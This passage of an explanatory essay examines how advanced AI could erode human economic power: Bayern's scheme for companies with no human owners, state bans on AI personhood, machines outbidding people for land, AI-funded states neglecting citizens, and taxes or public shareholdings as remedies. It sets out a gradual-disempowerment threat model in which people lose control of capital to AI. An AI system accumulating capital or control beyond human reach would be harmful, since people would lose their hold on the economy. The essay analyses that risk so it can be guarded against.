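However, the industrialists who displaced the aristocrats were people, who could keep what they earned. The history shows that a ruling class can lose its position peacefully, but this could happen to humanity only if AI systems could also keep what they earn. Trammell and Patel forecast the opposite for this reason. New firms make new fortunes today because founders own part of them, but if the founders are AI systems that somebody already owns, old fortunes last.

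The aristocrats' main asset, land, also couldn't multiply, while many of today's rich own shares in the companies building AI. The comparison fits people with little wealth better. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated supply chain.

Millidge's point about managers applies no matter who owns the new firms. Shareholders who can't follow what their companies are doing could legally own everything but direct very little of it. He thinks people might still live far better than today, even as their share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

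### Can machines own property?

American law doesn't let a machine own a house in its own name, as the law professor Bayern concedes in *Autonomous Organizations*. But Bayern argues that a founder can get round this by setting up a limited liability company, writing an operating agreement under which software makes the decisions, giving the company some assets, and then resigning as its last member. The company can then own property, sign contracts and sue, with no human owner. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) rejects the objection that courts might refuse to allow this.

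By June 2026, at least nine American state legislatures had passed or considered laws that deny AI legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had enacted theirs. Such laws might not stop Bayern's scheme, because it makes a company the legal owner. Utah also lets people form organisations governed by smart contracts, programs that carry out agreed rules automatically. *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation* lists similar laws in Tennessee and Wyoming.

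A bill introduced in Ohio would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). That would come closer to closing the gap, although a human director could still sign whatever the software recommended.

Banning AI systems from owning property has drawbacks too. Mowshowitz thinks AI systems would find it hard to do business without property rights, but with them would end up with all the capital, because they would invest better than people. The difficulty of doing business looks manageable, since employees buy and sell for their companies every day without owning what they trade. It is harder to know what a permanent ban would mean if some AI systems turned out to have interests of their own.

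### Paying for land and energy

Even if machines own nothing, they can raise the price of what people need. A company with human shareholders can outbid a farmer for land and cover it with solar panels.

Natural resources now earn about 5 percent of world income, but Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100 percent eventually, as robot factories and solar panels fill the available space. If the economy grows 100-fold while the supply of land stays the same and land's share of income rises from 5 to 50 percent, land becomes 1,000 times as expensive. A person whose income has risen 100-fold can then afford only a tenth as much land as before.

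So a guaranteed income in money might not protect people, while a guaranteed share of the land would. Taxes on land rents could also protect them. Trammell and Patel point out that such taxes can't raise more than the resources earn, which isn't much today. In the example, though, they could raise up to half of all income, so they would become most useful when people had the greatest need for them.

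Reserving energy for people would take far less from the machine economy than reserving farmland for food. All the energy people use now is only about 0.2 percent of what the economy would use at the 5-percent-of-sunlight ceiling described earlier, while farming takes up more than a third of the world's land.

### Would governments protect people they don't need?

Property rights and land taxes depend on a government that enforces them. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments would lose interest in enforcing them. They reason, much as *Gradual Disempowerment* does, that a state funded by revenue from AI, like one funded by oil, has little reason to educate its people or keep them healthy. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, partly because AI won't run out.

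Oil states have turned out very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that were desperately poor in the 1970s. Between 1995 and 2014, both received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people stayed extremely poor.

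Neither government needed its people's work, so something else must explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers provided public services to win support because they faced a credible threat of revolt. Norway was already a democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and its national fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

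These comparisons can't prove that institutions made the difference. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that two of its examples, Norway and Congo, differ in too many other ways. Economists disagree about other parts of the resource curse. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, rejects the claim that oil and gas necessarily crowd out manufacturing, citing the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway.

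Still, the record suggests that neglect is a risk rather than a certainty, and that strong democracies have a good chance of avoiding it. But AI could be a harder test than oil, because every oil state still needs people in its army, and an automated army could remove the threat that helped Omanis.

Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep some influence because they could still do damage, even if nobody needed their work. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that threats of violence would stop working too, as *Dos Capital* reports. A state that runs on machines would have less to fear from its citizens, and if it did fear them, it would have a reason to control them more tightly. Votes and courts that already bind the government look like a safer basis for people's influence than the threat of damage.

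### Comparing the remedies

Governments could wait and tax the machine economy once it exists. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend different taxes for two stages. They favour taxing consumption, including the AI services people buy for themselves, while people still consume most of what the economy makes. Taxes on compute or robots would discourage investment at that stage. Near-term revenue seems sufficient. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* reports on a scenario in which AI moves income from workers to owners, and federal debt would fall below its current share of GDP if the United States taxed those gains at ordinary rates.

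A consumption tax collects nothing from firms that sell only to one another. Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend taxing capital once AI systems use much of the output for their own purposes. They model an extreme case in which an AI entity owns all the capital, and people consume only what the government collects from that entity in tax. In the simplest version, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent, no matter how productive the AI is.

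Suppose the AI's capital is worth 100 and grows to 120 in a year, after the AI's own spending. A 4 percent tax on the 120 gives people 4.8 and leaves 115.2 to grow. An 11 percent tax gives them 13.2 in the first year, but from about the fourteenth year on they receive less each year than they would at 4 percent. Korinek and Lockwood show that 11 percent can be the better choice if people care more about spreading consumption evenly over time.

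The calculation assumes that a government can still collect taxes from an entity that owns everything. That may be the hardest part by then, so remedies that can start earlier have an advantage. A public fund could buy shares in AI companies now, or governments could give every citizen shares (universal basic capital). Either would pay out most if AI succeeded, without reducing the return on new investment. But a fund that pays out more of its income than other investors do will own a shrinking part of the economy, and shareholders can't control companies they can't understand.

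Trammell and Patel also mention a minimum spending rate for the rich. This is the most direct way to stop the thriftiest owners from taking over, because it forces some output into consumption. Mowshowitz objects that it would cause enormous waste and that nobody could clearly define spending. Requiring trusts and companies to pay out a fixed share of their profits to living people would avoid some of that waste, since the recipients could decide what to do with the money.

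Limiting what machines can own would keep the proceeds in human hands but wouldn't share them out. Public shareholdings would do that, but they leave open who controls the firms. Early and wide ownership of both shares and land, plus a ban on companies that have no human owners, is the combination that depends least on a future government's goodwill, though courts and police would still have to keep enforcing it.

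### How to tell control from its loss

People could still control the economy even as the share of output going to consumption fell. Under the saving rule described earlier, people in a fast-growing economy might freely choose to invest more than half of output. They would still be in charge if they could reverse that choice, for example if shareholders could vote to double the dividend and the company would pay it. But if companies that doubled their dividends kept losing so much business that no board dared to try, owners would have lost much of their control even while their wealth grew.

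Tax authorities could also trace ownership through companies and trusts to find what share of capital belongs to living people or elected governments able to spend the returns. If that share held steady through decades of fast growth, Millidge's forecast would look wrong. If it fell year after year while companies without members and trusts that no one can draw on grew, he would be right even if living standards were rising.

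Comparing the prices of food, housing and energy with a typical person's income would show whether machines were outbidding people. Rising incomes would help a typical household little if it could afford less land or food each decade.

Drago and Laine suggest tracking where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. But a state with a high share may either serve its people or neglect them. Better evidence would be whether a government that no longer depended on workers' taxes kept paying for its citizens' schools and hospitals, and whether voters could still remove it if it didn't.
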